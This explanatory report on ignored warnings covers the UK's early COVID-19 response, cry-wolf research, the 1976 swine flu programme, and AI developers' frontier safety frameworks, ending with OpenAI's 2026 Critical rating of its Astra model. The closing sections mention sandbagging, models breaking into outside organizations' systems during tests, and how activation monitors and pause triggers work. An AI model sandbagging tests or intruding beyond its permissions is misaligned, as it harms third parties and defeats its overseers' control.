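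At the second meeting, on 28 January, the scientists agreed on a worst case. *SAGE 2 minutes* (2020) describes it as similar to an influenza pandemic with no vaccine or specific treatment. The health department was to model it using its existing influenza assumptions. SAGE left the conditions for changing the government's approach unchanged and asked its modelling group, SPI-M, how Britain could slow the spread at home. A test for the virus would soon be ready, with a capacity of 400 to 500 tests a day.

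A Reuters investigation by Grey and MacAskill, published in April 2020, compares what the advisers privately thought with the official risk level, which the government's top medical advisers set. The table is based on the investigation.

| Date in 2020 | What had happened | Official risk to the UK |
|---|---|---|
| 13 January | Advisers studied Chinese reports of no significant spread between people | Very low |
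| 21 January | Advisers endorsed a higher level | Low |
| 30 January | Medical officers advised planning for a wider outbreak | Moderate |
| 21 February | Deaths in Iran and a cluster of cases in northern Italy | Still moderate |
| 12 March | Italy was in lockdown | High |

John Edmunds, one of the modellers, had technical trouble on the conference call of 21 February and nobody could hear him. He emailed afterwards to ask for the level to be raised to "high", but it did not change. The health department declined to tell Reuters how it defined the levels or what action they triggered.

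Little else changed in February. An executive at an Oxford research institute told Reuters that his laboratory could have run up to 1,000 tests a day from that month, twice the capacity SAGE had noted, but that the government never asked. The government did not ask outside laboratories for help until the middle of March. The Prime Minister, Boris Johnson, left the early meetings of the emergency committee, COBR, to his health secretary. He first chaired one on the virus on 2 March, 34 days after SAGE estimated that the epidemic was doubling every three to four days.

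On the same day SPI-M reported that the virus was very probably spreading steadily in Britain. If it behaved as it had in China and went unrestrained, up to 80 per cent of people could catch it and one in a hundred of those infected might die, or more than 500,000 people. On 3 March Johnson said that the country was "extremely well prepared", and Whitty, beside him, said that the number of infections would probably be "a lot lower". The government advised people to avoid social contact on 16 March and imposed a lockdown on 23 March.

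### The Inquiry's findings and the dispute about 23,000 deaths

Baroness Hallett, the inquiry's chair, called February 2020 "a lost month" in *Module 2 report core decision making and political governance*. In her statement of 20 November 2025, she said the warning signs were there once scientific advisers knew that China had far more serious cases than it reported and that the virus had left the country. Imperial had concluded both in January. She found that all four UK governments had failed to appreciate the scale of the threat, partly because of misleading assurances that the UK was properly prepared. None had planned for a lockdown. She thought the lockdown might have been shorter or, conceivably, unnecessary if the measures of 16 March had come earlier.

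Her best-known figure is that locking down a week earlier would have reduced deaths in England's first wave by about 23,000, or 48 per cent. The report's summary stated that modelling "has established" this. In February 2026 Ed Humpherson, the head of the statistics regulator, told the Inquiry that the word "established" overstated how certain the figure was (*Presentation of modelling in the Module 2 report*, 2026). He had also confirmed with Ferguson that the scenario moved the voluntary measures of 16 March forward by a week along with the lockdown. The scientific paper behind the figure did not make this clear, so readers thought the figure showed the effect of moving the lockdown alone.

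The Inquiry's secretary, Ben Connah (2026), accepted in a reply that "established" was too definitive, but he stood by the finding, which he said rested on all the evidence and not on one model. Subtracting the paper's highest and lowest estimates from the 48,600 people who died gives between about 10,000 and 33,000 fewer deaths. *Estimating the effects of lockdown timing on COVID-19 cases and deaths* used a different method and estimated about 34,000 fewer deaths.

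According to Johnston (2026), in *Covid inquiry under fire after claim 23,000 lives could have been saved*, Carl Heneghan and Tom Jefferson objected that the model's assumptions are impossible to test, that it mixes the effects of the law with those of voluntary caution, and that the work was not a peer-reviewed and replicated study in a journal. The first two objections are fair. The third is at least partly wrong, because the 48 per cent figure comes from a paper in *Science Translational Medicine*.

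In The Spectator, the statistician Simon Wood disputes the model's assumption that infections were surging right up to the first lockdown. He and a colleague reworked Imperial's own model and reached a different conclusion. If infections were already falling by 23 March, an earlier legal order would have saved fewer lives, and earlier voluntary caution would have saved more. According to UnHerd, people changed their behaviour after watching Italy and China, and a government could not easily have made that happen sooner. So the 23,000 is best read as a rough estimate of what taking every measure a week earlier might have achieved, if the public had gone along with it.

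Other critics argue that the early models overstated the epidemic itself. The modellers assumed that everyone in an age group was equally likely to catch the virus and pass it on. But people with the most contacts tend to catch it first and then become immune, which slows the spread among the rest. The critics point out that in most European countries, no more than about a tenth of the population caught the virus in the first wave. According to UnHerd (2025), the same modellers predicted an unprecedented loss of life in Sweden, which relied mostly on voluntary measures and had one of the lowest rates of excess deaths in western Europe.

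Sweden's experience challenges the view that only a legal lockdown could have stopped the epidemic. But people there and elsewhere changed their behaviour, so the first wave didn't show what would have happened if nobody had. Sweden's experience also does less to weaken the case for preparing. If a fifth of the population had caught the virus instead of four fifths, and one in a hundred of them had died, Britain would still have lost about 134,000 people. That is the low end of Woolhouse's January range, and even at that level tests and protective equipment were worth buying. By 10 June 2020, after eleven weeks of lockdown, Britain had more than 41,000 confirmed deaths (Lawless, 2020).

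### Taiwan and the United States

Taiwan faced a greater risk of imported cases from Wuhan than Britain did. In early 2019, about 8,000 air passengers a month traveled from Wuhan to Taiwan's two main cities and about 1,900 to London, according to figures from Wu and colleagues.

Its government also acted before anyone had published an estimate. On 31 December 2019, when only a cluster of unexplained pneumonia had been reported, officials began checking passengers on flights from Wuhan before they left the aircraft. Taiwan sent two experts to Wuhan in mid-January and activated its epidemic command centre on 20 January, the day before it confirmed its first case. It then restricted arrivals, quarantined travellers, traced contacts and rationed masks. By the end of 2020 it had recorded seven deaths from COVID-19 in a population of more than 23 million, without a national lockdown.

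The first of these steps, meeting a few flights a week, costs almost nothing, so under the cost-loss rule it is worthwhile even if a dangerous epidemic is only 1 per cent likely. Taiwan could do this within hours because it had created the command centre and its legal powers after SARS reached the island in 2003.

Taiwan is only one case, and people usually choose it because it did so well. Passenger numbers from Wuhan also measure only part of the danger. Thousands of Britons were on holiday in Italy the week the outbreak there came to light, and checks on Chinese flights would have missed them. SAGE may also have been right about the temperature checks. In April 2020 Ferguson estimated that Britain had detected only a third of the infected people who arrived. But Taiwan did not rely on checks alone. It could also quarantine arrivals and trace the contacts of those it missed.

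The United States accepted the warning but acted late on every measure except one, and lost most of February. On 31 January it barred most foreign nationals who had recently been in China. But it could not tell how far the virus had already spread at home, because the first test kits from its Centers for Disease Control and Prevention did not work properly in many state laboratories. The health department's inspector general later traced the failure to weak internal controls at the agency.

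### What the five explanations account for

Lack of clarity explains the inaction before 17 January well, and adequately explains why Britain did not lock down in January or early February. It does not explain why nobody asked the Oxford laboratory for tests. By March the government did face real confusion. Lawless reports that Ferguson told MPs scientists had underestimated at the time how widely the virus had spread in the country. But they lacked that information largely because Britain had so few tests, even though it had had since January to get more.

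The influenza plan seems to have affected what officials thought they could do about COVID-19 more than whether they believed the warning. One senior Conservative told Reuters that planners had thought of COVID-19 as a "nasty flu". Scientists who were involved deny that the plan clouded their judgment, and point out that its worst case was as bad as anything people predicted for COVID-19. Hallett likewise found that the governments knew up to 80 per cent of the population might catch the virus. But officials could accept the warning and still do very little if they believed that nothing would stop the epidemic. The British strategy of 2011 presumed that the government would not restrict people's movements. By the end of January, Whitty was telling politicians in private that a virus which escaped China could only be slowed down, not stopped. Edmunds said that his group did not model a lockdown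 because it "didn't seem to be on the agenda".

Growth bias fits the evidence less well. Official advisers had the doubling time on 28 January and knew how to use it. Ministers may not have grasped what it meant, but there is little direct evidence either way.

Filtering was worst in Wuhan, where officials kept evidence from their own experts as well as from foreigners. In Britain, the scientists' alarm had reached the two most senior advisers by 24 January. The evidence on whether it went higher is mixed. Johnson did not chair a meeting until March, but a Downing Street aide told Reuters that he received updates at least daily from mid-February. In Scotland, a senior health scientist, David Crossman, told the Inquiry he did not know whether he "would have had much traction" if he had voiced his concerns more loudly. The Inquiry, in *Core decision-making and political governance* (Hallett,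 2025), took this as a sign that Scotland's chief medical officer was not engaging with him.

The way the advisers presented the warning accounts for more of the British delay. In private Woolhouse wrote of a "completely overwhelmed health system". Three days later the SAGE minutes compared the worst case to influenza and proposed nothing ministers could approve immediately. This is partly because SAGE, as Hallett notes, gives a consensus view limited to scientific matters and does not make policy. Edmunds also mentioned not wanting to panic people unnecessarily. In a memoir extract published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024), Farrar suggests that an earlier backlash over an expensive stockpile of the drug Tamiflu may have made Whitty wary.

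The government moved faster once the advice became blunt. Hallett describes the mid-March advice as clear and compelling, and the lockdown followed within about ten days. But SPI-M had already warned in writing on 2 March that more than 500,000 people could die, two weeks before the measures of 16 March. To be persuasive, a warning may have needed to include a recommended action as well as an estimate of deaths.

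Of the five explanations, the lack of an agreed response best fits the comparison between countries. Britain had ranked a pandemic as its top risk and had a well-rehearsed strategy, but the strategy was for a different disease and ruled out the measures that other governments would soon use. The conditions for escalation led only to a review. By 21 February the outbreak in northern Italy had in all likelihood satisfied the condition of steady spread outside China, but the advisers who met that day left the risk level unchanged. If SAGE had attached an action to that condition in January, such as calling in every suitable laboratory, Britain would have had at least three more weeks of testing before the middle of March.

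This explanation is also incomplete, because it can explain why the government had no suitable plan on 28 January but not why it still had none a month later, though a few officials could have drafted one by then. The most likely reasons are the belief that the virus was unstoppable and Johnson's absence from the early meetings. According to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Inquiry publishes second report and 19 recommendations* (2025), a lockdown was already unavoidable by the time anyone considered it.

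The autumn of 2020 is a harder test for several of the explanations. By then scientists understood the virus, testing had expanded, and advisers had predicted a second wave for months. Every government in the UK had already imposed a lockdown and knew how to do it. The Welsh government still took 18 days to introduce a short lockdown after advisers told it on 5 October that it needed more restrictions, and the British government did not order one in England until November. In Scotland ministers used strict local measures quickly, and cases grew more gradually. The warning was clear and the plans existed, so the remaining obstacle was probably the harm that restrictions would do. Ministers knew about that harm from the spring, and it would begin at once, while the deaths they might prevent were still several weeks away.

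## Whether false alarms wear out the response

Most remedies for ignored warnings would make organizations act on more warnings, and most of the additional ones would be false. In the earlier calculation, about 85 per cent of even a good system's warnings were false. If people respond less readily after each false alarm, acting on more warnings now could lead them to ignore a true one later. Researchers call this the cry-wolf effect.

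More warnings can be worthwhile even if false alarms do make people less responsive. That system gave 585 warnings, of which 90 were true. If an organization acts on all of them at a cost of 1 million each, and each true warning lets it avert a loss of 50 million, it gains about 3.9 billion. Acting on the same terms on a stricter system that gave only 200 warnings, of which 70 were true, would gain it 3.3 billion. The noisier system is therefore better unless the extra false alarms lead people to ignore more than about 16 per cent of its warnings.

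### Laboratory experiments

The Israeli psychologist Shlomo Breznitz did the early laboratory work and collected it in *Cry Wolf* (1984). When he threatened volunteers with something painful, cancelled the threat and then repeated it, they feared it less the second time. In other experiments he varied how probable the threat was and how late he cancelled it. A false alarm can therefore weaken fear, but an official can order an evacuation without feeling afraid.

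*The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making* (LeClerc and Joslyn, 2015) reports an experiment in which 388 students played road managers who decided on each of 60 winter nights whether to salt the roads. The full figures are in LeClerc's 2014 dissertation, *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty*. Salting cost 1,000 dollars and an untreated frost cost 5,000, so the cost-loss rule called for salting whenever the chance of frost was at least 20 per cent. A computer advised most of the students when to salt, and LeClerc varied the chance of frost at which it advised salting. Frost occurred on 18 of the 60 nights.

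| Computer advised salting when the chance of frost was at least | Nights it advised salting | Share of that advice that was a false alarm | Frosts it missed | Average trust in the forecasts (1 to 6) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 56 | 68% | 0 | 2.3 |
| 20% | 45 | 64% | 2 | 2.6 |
| 30% | 30 | 60% | 6 | 2.7 |
| 40% | 15 | 53% | 11 | 2.8 |

Trust rose as false alarms fell, but compliance did not keep rising with it. The students followed the advice most at the 20 and 30 per cent levels. At 40 per cent, the advice had no more influence than no advice at all, perhaps because it missed 11 of the 18 frosts. According to Insurance Journal's *How ‘Crying Wolf’ in Bad Weather Warnings Erodes Public Compliance* (2015), the researchers called the cry-wolf effect moderate.

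Some students also saw the probability of frost. Among those whose computer used the correct 20 per cent level, seeing the probability cut the average expected cost of a night's decision from 1,050 dollars to 991. Perfect decisions would have cost 920. Raising the level to 30 per cent without stating the probability cut the cost only to 1,033, a difference that could be due to chance. LeClerc concluded that stating the probability improves decisions more than reducing false alarms does. People who know that a warning means a 25 per cent chance also have less reason to feel deceived when nothing happens.

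### Tornadoes, floods and sirens

The strongest evidence that false alarms increase deaths comes from American tornadoes. *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009) compared tornadoes from 1986 to 2004 in areas with different false-alarm ratios, the share of warnings that no tornado followed. It estimated 12 to 29 per cent more deaths and 14 to 32 per cent more injuries where the ratio was one standard deviation higher, other things being equal. Forecasters have since raised their threshold for warning. As a result, they miss more tornadoes and give people less time to take cover, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice*, but Simmons still sees merit in fewer false alarms.

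Kotani, Ogawa and Matsushima (2025), in *Does the performance of a flood early warning system affect casualties*, examined municipalities hit by Japan's 2018 floods and concluded that frequent false alarms probably worsen flood damage.

Surveys of individuals give a less consistent picture. Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, asked residents of the south-eastern United States about tornado warnings. The actual false-alarm ratio in a county did not predict whether residents took shelter or how common they thought false alarms were. Those who thought false alarms were more common were, if anything, more likely to take shelter. Watanabe, Kotani and colleagues (2026), in *Emotional responses and perceptions of false alarms in flood warnings*, surveyed 997 residents of the Japanese region of Kyushu and also found no link between actual and perceived ratios. In this survey, however,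 people who thought false alarms were common were less likely to evacuate. This effect was weaker among those who felt relieved or pleased when a flood did not come.

The studies of casualties and the surveys may both be right. Some areas have many false alarms because their storms are hard to forecast, and a statistical comparison can only partly allow for this. The surveys rely on what people say they did. If the actual false alarm ratio matters, it must affect behavior through something other than people's estimates of it, such as a habit of waiting to see. In Carnation, a town in Washington state where a siren has repeatedly gone off by mistake, a resident told Nautilus that she would now wait to find out whether an alarm was real.

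One false alarm seems to do little harm. On 26 October 2024, Israel's earthquake system mistook a planned military explosion for a magnitude 5.2 earthquake and alerted more than a million people. Yagoda-Biran, Nof and Zwebner (2026), in *Monitoring public reaction to an unnecessary earthquake early warning alert*, surveyed 1,043 people soon afterwards, including some who had not received the alert. People remained willing to follow earthquake alerts and tolerated false ones, though less than they tolerated false missile alerts. Mackie (2023), in *False Alarm and Near Miss Considerations*, distinguishes one false alarm from many and writes that people who understand why a false alarm happened usually respond just as well next time. Victoria University of Wellington's *As communities face more frequent hazard warnings, we need better systems* (2026) gives the same condition, that people understand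 the basis for the warning.

Frequent alerts can become less effective even when the danger is real. According to the University of Michigan's *Researchers find lifesaving impact of early warning systems in Ukraine* (2023), people's responses to air-raid alerts and government messages prevented up to 45 per cent of casualties in the first months of the war, but the alerts became less effective over time. False alarms need not be the cause, since people who have to work and sleep may also tire of true ones.

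### Swine flu in 1976

In January 1976 influenza broke out at Fort Dix, an army training camp in New Jersey, and one recruit died. The federal Center for Disease Control (CDC) found a swine influenza virus in four patients, including the dead man. Experts believed a similar virus had caused the pandemic of 1918, which killed about 500,000 Americans. In *The Swine Flu Affair*, a review commissioned by the health secretary, Neustadt and Fineberg (1978) report that 13 soldiers had fallen ill with the virus and up to 500 may have caught it. Investigators found no human outbreak anywhere else in the world.

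When CDC's advisers met on 10 March, most privately thought that a pandemic had a 2 to 20 per cent chance, but none argued for a figure aloud. Nobody knew how severe a pandemic would be. David Sencer, CDC's director, then wrote a memo that called widespread swine flu "a strong possibility" and the decision "go or no go". Manufacturers needed an answer within two weeks so that they could buy the eggs in which they grow vaccine. On 15 March the health secretary, David Mathews, presented the risk as a definite forecast, writing to the budget director that the virus was projected to "kill one million Americans in 1976".

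President Ford announced that month that the government would vaccinate the whole population, and Congress provided $135 million. In July, after months without a case, he asked his top health official whether anything had changed. The official said no, because a pandemic was still possible and its probability still unknown. Most specialists felt that the odds were dropping every week, but nobody could tell Ford that the probability had fallen because nobody had given him one to begin with.

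Vaccination began on 1 October, and more than 40 million civilians had the injection in eleven weeks, twice as many as in any earlier influenza season. The pandemic never came, and doctors reported only one case that they could not trace directly to pigs. In November they began reporting Guillain-Barré syndrome, a paralysing and occasionally fatal disorder, among vaccinated people, and the government suspended the programme on 16 December. *Guillain-Barre syndrome following vaccination in the National Influenza Immunization Program* counts 1,098 patients between October and January, 532 of them recently vaccinated. It attributes just under one case per 100,000 vaccinations to the vaccine, or about 400 cases among 40 million people. Neustadt and Fineberg put the risk of death at 1 in 2 million, or about 20 deaths.

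Heeding the warning in March was reasonable. Suppose that even a mild pandemic would have killed 8,000 of those 40 million people, and that the vaccine would have saved them all. With a 2 per cent chance of a pandemic, vaccination would save 160 lives on average and cause about 20 deaths. It would save more lives than it took as long as the chance was above a quarter of 1 per cent. By October, after eight months without another outbreak, the chance may have been that low, but officials had already committed to vaccinating everyone.

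Neustadt and Fineberg's main criticism was that Sencer had combined several decisions into one. The egg supply set a deadline for making the vaccine but not for injecting it. In the chapter *Reflections*, they argue that he should have separated the two decisions and made injections depend on a trigger that everyone could understand, such as a second outbreak of a given size. They also wanted officials to write down their assumptions at the start and say what evidence would change the plan. One adviser, Russell Alexander, had asked in March when the government should stop preparing to vaccinate and store the vaccine instead, but nobody answered him.

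Sencer's side had a serious argument against storing the vaccine. A vaccine takes about two weeks to protect people, but influenza makes them ill within days, and air travellers could spread it across the country before clinics opened. Sceptical state officials later said they could have planned and vaccinated within two months, which might have been too slow. Storing the vaccine would have avoided harm in the likelier case that no pandemic came, but it would have risked some lives if one did.

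It is harder to say whether the affair made people less willing to respond later. *Responding to Vaccine Safety Signals during Pandemic Influenza* cites a lasting effect on people's willingness to seek vaccination and a loss of confidence in decision-makers, and NEJM Clinician calls concern about Guillain-Barré a major factor in the lower acceptance of later influenza vaccines. But people were reacting to a response that caused harm, which may do more damage than a false alarm that only wastes time. In 1978 Neustadt and Fineberg thought the effect on the general public was small, but they found the officials and scientific advisers much more shaken. Sencer lost his post in early 1977, partly because his superiors thought the affair had made him less effective.

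### The dispute over the 2009 pandemic

Sencer and Millar noted in *Reflections on the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program* (2006) that newspapers were again suggesting that an influenza pandemic was due. A pandemic came in 2009, when a different swine influenza virus spread around the world. Meyer classifies the response as an over-reaction in *Over- and under-reaction to transboundary threats* (2016). He writes that WHO predicted the spread correctly but was slow to recognize and announce that the virus was no more lethal than ordinary influenza. He also cites undisclosed conflicts of interest among experts on influential committees.

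The case that WHO communicated badly is stronger than the case that it raised a false alarm. According to *Pandemic Influenza Planning, United States, 1978–2008*, the definition of a pandemic at the time depended on how far a disease had spread, not on how lethal it was. The warning was true by that definition. A committee that reviewed WHO's performance found no evidence of malfeasance but criticized the lack of a clear measure of severity. Many people who heard the word "pandemic" probably expected many deaths.

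*Public views of the UK media and government reaction* found general public support in Britain for how the government had handled the pandemic, and little sign that the public agreed with critics who accused it of over-reacting. However, people in the study thought the vaccine was a greater risk to them than the disease.

Earlier alarms had not made health officials less willing to act. Meyer writes that experience with bird flu had convinced epidemiologists that early, decisive action could contain a lethal virus. They remembered that episode as a success, but they might have drawn the opposite lesson if they had remembered it as a false alarm.

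### Successes that look like false alarms

Suppose an organization acts on all 585 warnings in the earlier example and prevents the harm in 60 of the 90 true cases. An auditor then finds harm after only 30 warnings and reports that 95 per cent were false alarms, when the real figure is 85 per cent. This error grows as the organization prevents more harm. If the organization responds to the audit by ignoring weaker warnings, it will lose some of the protection that raised its apparent false-alarm rate.

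Researchers can mostly tell false tornado alarms from correct ones, because taking shelter does not stop a tornado. But an army that reinforces a border may deter the attack, and a bank that raises money in time may avoid a run, so a correct warning can look like a false alarm. False-alarm counts for wars or bank failures are therefore not comparable with those for tornadoes.

Auditors can reduce the error by checking the danger itself as well as the damage. In a survey by Watanabe and colleagues, most Kyushu residents counted a flood warning as correct if the river reached a hazardous level or overflowed. Israeli officers had no such measure when they dismissed the nearly correct April 2023 warning about Hamas as a false alarm.

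Another way to tell whether a warning was false is to look at people whom the response did not protect. About four in five Americans went without the vaccine in 1976, and they did not catch swine flu either, so that warning really was a false alarm. The closure of much of Europe's airspace after an Icelandic volcano erupted in April 2010 is harder to judge from accidents alone, since grounded aircraft can't crash. Meyer reports that daily flights fell by more than 80 per cent within three days and that the industry lost over 1.7 billion dollars. The authorities then changed how they measured the ash and, five days after the eruption, began to allow flights depending on its concentration.

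### When over-reaction is worse than under-reaction

Meyer defines both errors as failures to respond in time and in a way that matches the threat's probability, severity and nature. He compares six cases and asks what went wrong in each.

| What went wrong | Under-reaction | Over-reaction |
|---|---|---|
| Judging how likely the harm was | 11 September 2001; Ukraine 2014 | Ash cloud 2010 |
| Judging how severe it would be | 11 September 2001; financial crisis 2008 | Influenza 2009 |
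| Choosing the scope of the response | Financial crisis 2008 | Iraq 2003; ash cloud 2010 |
| Choosing the scale of the response | Ukraine 2014 | Iraq 2003; influenza 2009 |

Under-reactions also tend to come too late, and over-reactions tend to come too early. Meyer uses "scale" to mean the resources spent, and a response has the wrong scope if it backfires or creates serious new risks. The 1976 swine flu programme would mainly involve errors of scale and timing, though Mathews's note also overstated the probability and severity.

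Meyer does not think either error is always worse and says nobody knows which is more frequent, but the typology helps to separate the cases. Officials lose little by overestimating a danger if their response is cheap and easy to stop. Waiting is then usually the worse mistake, especially when the harm grows quickly or cannot be undone. Over-reaction becomes worse when the response is irreversible, uses money needed elsewhere or causes harm itself. The invasion of Iraq met all three conditions. The ash ban was expensive, but the authorities could relax it within days.

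The cost-loss rule accounts for this if the cost of acting includes the harm that acting may do. Suppose a measure costs 1 million and would avert a loss of 50 million, but has a 2 per cent chance of causing 100 million in damage. Its expected cost is then 3 million, so it is worthwhile only if the probability of the loss is above 6 per cent, instead of 2 per cent. A half-sized response can also be the worst choice. Meyer notes that flood protection and vaccination need a minimum scale to work, so a government that builds half a levee may spend the money and still suffer the flood.

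He also warns that officials tend to learn too much from the last crisis. After a visible failure, people who predicted disaster gain influence, though they may simply be pessimists, while a success makes leaders complacent. This part of his argument is a hypothesis, since it rests on six well-known cases that he chose for a pilot study.

### From the public to professionals

Most of the evidence on false alarms comes from members of the public or students. The result on stating probabilities is the most likely to apply to professionals, because LeClerc's students had to make a professional's decision with a known cost and loss. Explaining why a false alarm happened should also work inside an organization, where the people who gave the warning can talk directly to those who acted on it.

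It is less clear that professionals would judge false-alarm ratios any better than the public does. They can keep records, but an officer who relies on memory may be as wrong as a resident of Kyushu. People who choose warning systems may also misjudge false alarms. *Preferences for Warning Signal Quality* (Ugarov, Gaduh and McGee, 2026) reports a laboratory experiment in which, when a harm was unlikely, the amount people would pay for a warning did not fall enough as false alarms became more costly. Managers who made the same mistake would buy systems that give their staff too many false alarms about rare dangers.

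The loss of fear that Breznitz measured probably affects officials less, because they are often not in danger themselves. Sencer's dismissal suggests that the risk to their careers matters more. Direct evidence that false alarms wear officials out is mostly anecdotal. Historians dispute the usual example, Israel's alert of May 1973. The suggestion that a backlash over Tamiflu made Whitty cautious in 2020 comes from one colleague's memoir.

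An experiment could settle much of this in a job where warnings arrive daily, such as computer security. Researchers would randomly assign 50 teams to a low alert threshold, which produces many false alarms, and 50 to a higher one. Within each group, some teams would see a probability with every alert and the others would not. During the year, each team would receive the same 20 simulated attacks, mixed in with its real alerts. If teams with few false alarms investigated 80 per cent of the simulated attacks in time and teams with many investigated 70 per cent, the 1,000 attacks in each group should be enough to detect the difference. In the second year, every team would use the same threshold, so researchers could see whether worn-out teams recover.

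Pandemics and wars are too rare for such an experiment. Researchers could instead ask officials in many departments to record, for each warning, how likely they think the harm is and what they decide to do. When the same new warning reaches several departments, researchers could compare officials whose department had just acted on a false alarm with officials whose department had not.

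## How AI warning indicators work and what happened when they fired

Companies that build advanced AI have tried to agree in advance on how they will respond, as aid agencies do for floods. They test new models for dangerous abilities, and twelve of them have published rules, usually called frontier safety frameworks, on what they will do if they find any. Anthropic published the first one in September 2023, according to Williams and Freund in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*.

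Aid agencies can use records of past floods to set a trigger. AI developers are mostly writing rules for harms that have never happened, so they have much less evidence for choosing tests and trigger levels.

### From a test result to a duty

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three kinds of ability: helping to make biological or chemical weapons, attacking computer systems, and speeding up AI research itself. It deals only with severe harm, which OpenAI defines as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Each kind of ability has two thresholds, High and Critical.

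A model counts as High in cybersecurity if it removes bottlenecks to cyberattacks, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-protected targets. It counts as Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets given only a general goal.

OpenAI must have adequate safeguards for a High model before releasing it. A Critical model also needs safeguards during development, even if the company never plans to release it. Until OpenAI has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard, it must "halt further development".

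Getting from a test to a duty takes five steps:

1. Staff run automated tests on a version of the model that rarely refuses requests, since a refusal would hide an ability. OpenAI has chosen beforehand a score that suggests the model may have reached a threshold.
2. Staff send the results to the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of OpenAI's own leaders.
3. The group decides whether the model has crossed the threshold. It can first ask for a deeper study, for example by outside experts.
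4. If the model has crossed it, the group judges whether the proposed safeguards reduce the risk enough.
5. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive names, makes the final decision.

A score alone therefore does not fire the trigger, because people have to interpret it at step 3. In Bangladesh, by contrast, the cash went out when the forecast passed 20.35 metres, and nobody had to decide what the number meant. OpenAI has some reason to want judgement here. It treats any test result as a lower bound on a model's abilities, because users may later find better ways to draw them out. A model might also do badly in a test on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging.

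### Alert thresholds and tracked levels

Google DeepMind calls its capability thresholds critical capability levels. *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) describes them as levels at which a model may pose a heightened risk of severe harm unless the developer takes precautions. Before releasing a model that has reached one, Google reviews a safety case, a detailed argument that it has reduced the risk to a manageable level. In September 2025 it extended these reviews to large-scale internal use of models that could greatly speed up AI research.

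Because safeguards take time to build, Google also runs early-warning tests with an alert threshold below the critical level. How far below depends on how fast models improve. Suppose a model's score rises by 10 points a month, the company tests every two months, and it needs three months to prepare safeguards. The alert threshold should then be 50 points below the critical level. In the worst case, the score passes the alert threshold just after a test and rises 20 points before the next one, leaving 30 points, or three months. If progress doubles to 20 points a month, the score could rise 40 points between tests, leaving the company half a month with the same threshold.

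In April 2026 Google added tracked capability levels in certain areas to spot less extreme risks sooner. Google wants to evaluate these risks in their own right, whereas alert thresholds give notice of extreme risks.

Anthropic's first policy set a fixed sixfold buffer in effective compute, which combines the computing power used in training with improvements in method. According to the change log in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company dropped the number in October 2024 because the science of testing could not yet support a precise one. That is a fair reason, but a company that can't say how large its buffer is can't easily tell when it has used it up.

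### Who decides and who can object

At OpenAI, the chief executive or a delegate appoints the members of the Safety Advisory Group and can decide without it. Under the company's framework, the group explicitly has no power to "filibuster". The board of directors can reverse these decisions. At Anthropic, the chief executive and an official called the Responsible Scaling Officer decide together. They need approval from the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, only when the case for going ahead depends heavily on rivals' models posing similar risks anyway.

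In December 2025 Stelling, Murray and colleagues at SaferAI, which rates companies' risk management, scored all twelve frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power (*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*). Anthropic scored highest, at 34 per cent, and Cohere lowest, at 8 per cent. The table gives the median score for each part of the assessment, and the score a company would get if it matched the best company on every criterion.

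| | Median | Best of every peer combined |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |
| Treating risks, including continuous monitoring | 21% | 54% |
| Governance, including people who can challenge management | 20% | 75% |
| Overall | 18% | 54% |

The gap is widest for governance, where other industries offer many examples to copy. Eight of the twelve companies scored zero for having an executive in charge of risk, while Anthropic scored 75 per cent. Seven scored zero on internal audit. Stelling and colleagues also found that most companies use phrases such as "may consider" for major steps like pausing development, so outsiders can't easily tell whether a company has kept its word.

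These scores measure what companies have written down, and companies may do more than they promise. They also have a legal reason to promise little, because California can fine developers up to 1 million dollars for violating their own frameworks, although it is still unclear what counts as a violation. The assessment predates the changes that Anthropic and Google made in 2026.

### Astra, August and September 2026

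OpenAI rated a model Critical for the first time in the summer of 2026. In the weeks before, models from OpenAI and Anthropic had broken into the systems of outside organizations during tests, including Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and Meta had reported a similar intrusion.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI concluded | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| February | A model was High in cybersecurity for the first time | Released it with safeguards against misuse |
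| 7 August | It "cannot rule out" that Astra, an unreleased model, was Critical | Paused work on Astra that did not meet new security rules |
| 18 August | Its safeguards had to cover all stages of training | Set out new safeguards and kept its largest planned training run on hold |
| 28 August | The new requirements were in place | Restarted the large run |
| 1 September | Astra was Critical, and its safeguards were good enough for release | Announced limits on access to its strongest abilities |
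| 3 September | | Released it as GPT-6 Astra |

OpenAI wrote in its first announcement, *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), that it had tested Astra over the previous few days and reached its conclusion the night before. It isolated its test environments, restricted Astra's access to networks and tools, and began monitoring everything the model did as an agent. The chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that day that OpenAI needed "a little longer" but "hopefully not too long", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI pauses AI model work amid cyber concerns* (2026).

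OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the statement of 18 August, describes an indicator tied to a specific response. Detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token, a small unit of text, and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes. If the system finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. They have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm, and if they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the work.

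This avoids a common problem with triggers, because doubt leads to a pause instead of a debate. The supervisors of Silicon Valley Bank, by contrast, had no deadline, and doubt led them to gather more evidence. The drawback is that monitoring uses about 20 per cent as much computing power as the work it monitors.

On 1 September, OpenAI gave its evidence for the Critical rating in *Path to Astra* (2026). Astra scored 100 per cent on a test of turning known flaws into working attacks. Because those flaws might have been in its training data, staff built a second test from 20 serious flaws made public more recently. Astra did much better on it than GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's previous model, and used two previously unknown flaws. Experts then found that it could break through the defences of a well-protected browser and a well-protected operating system.

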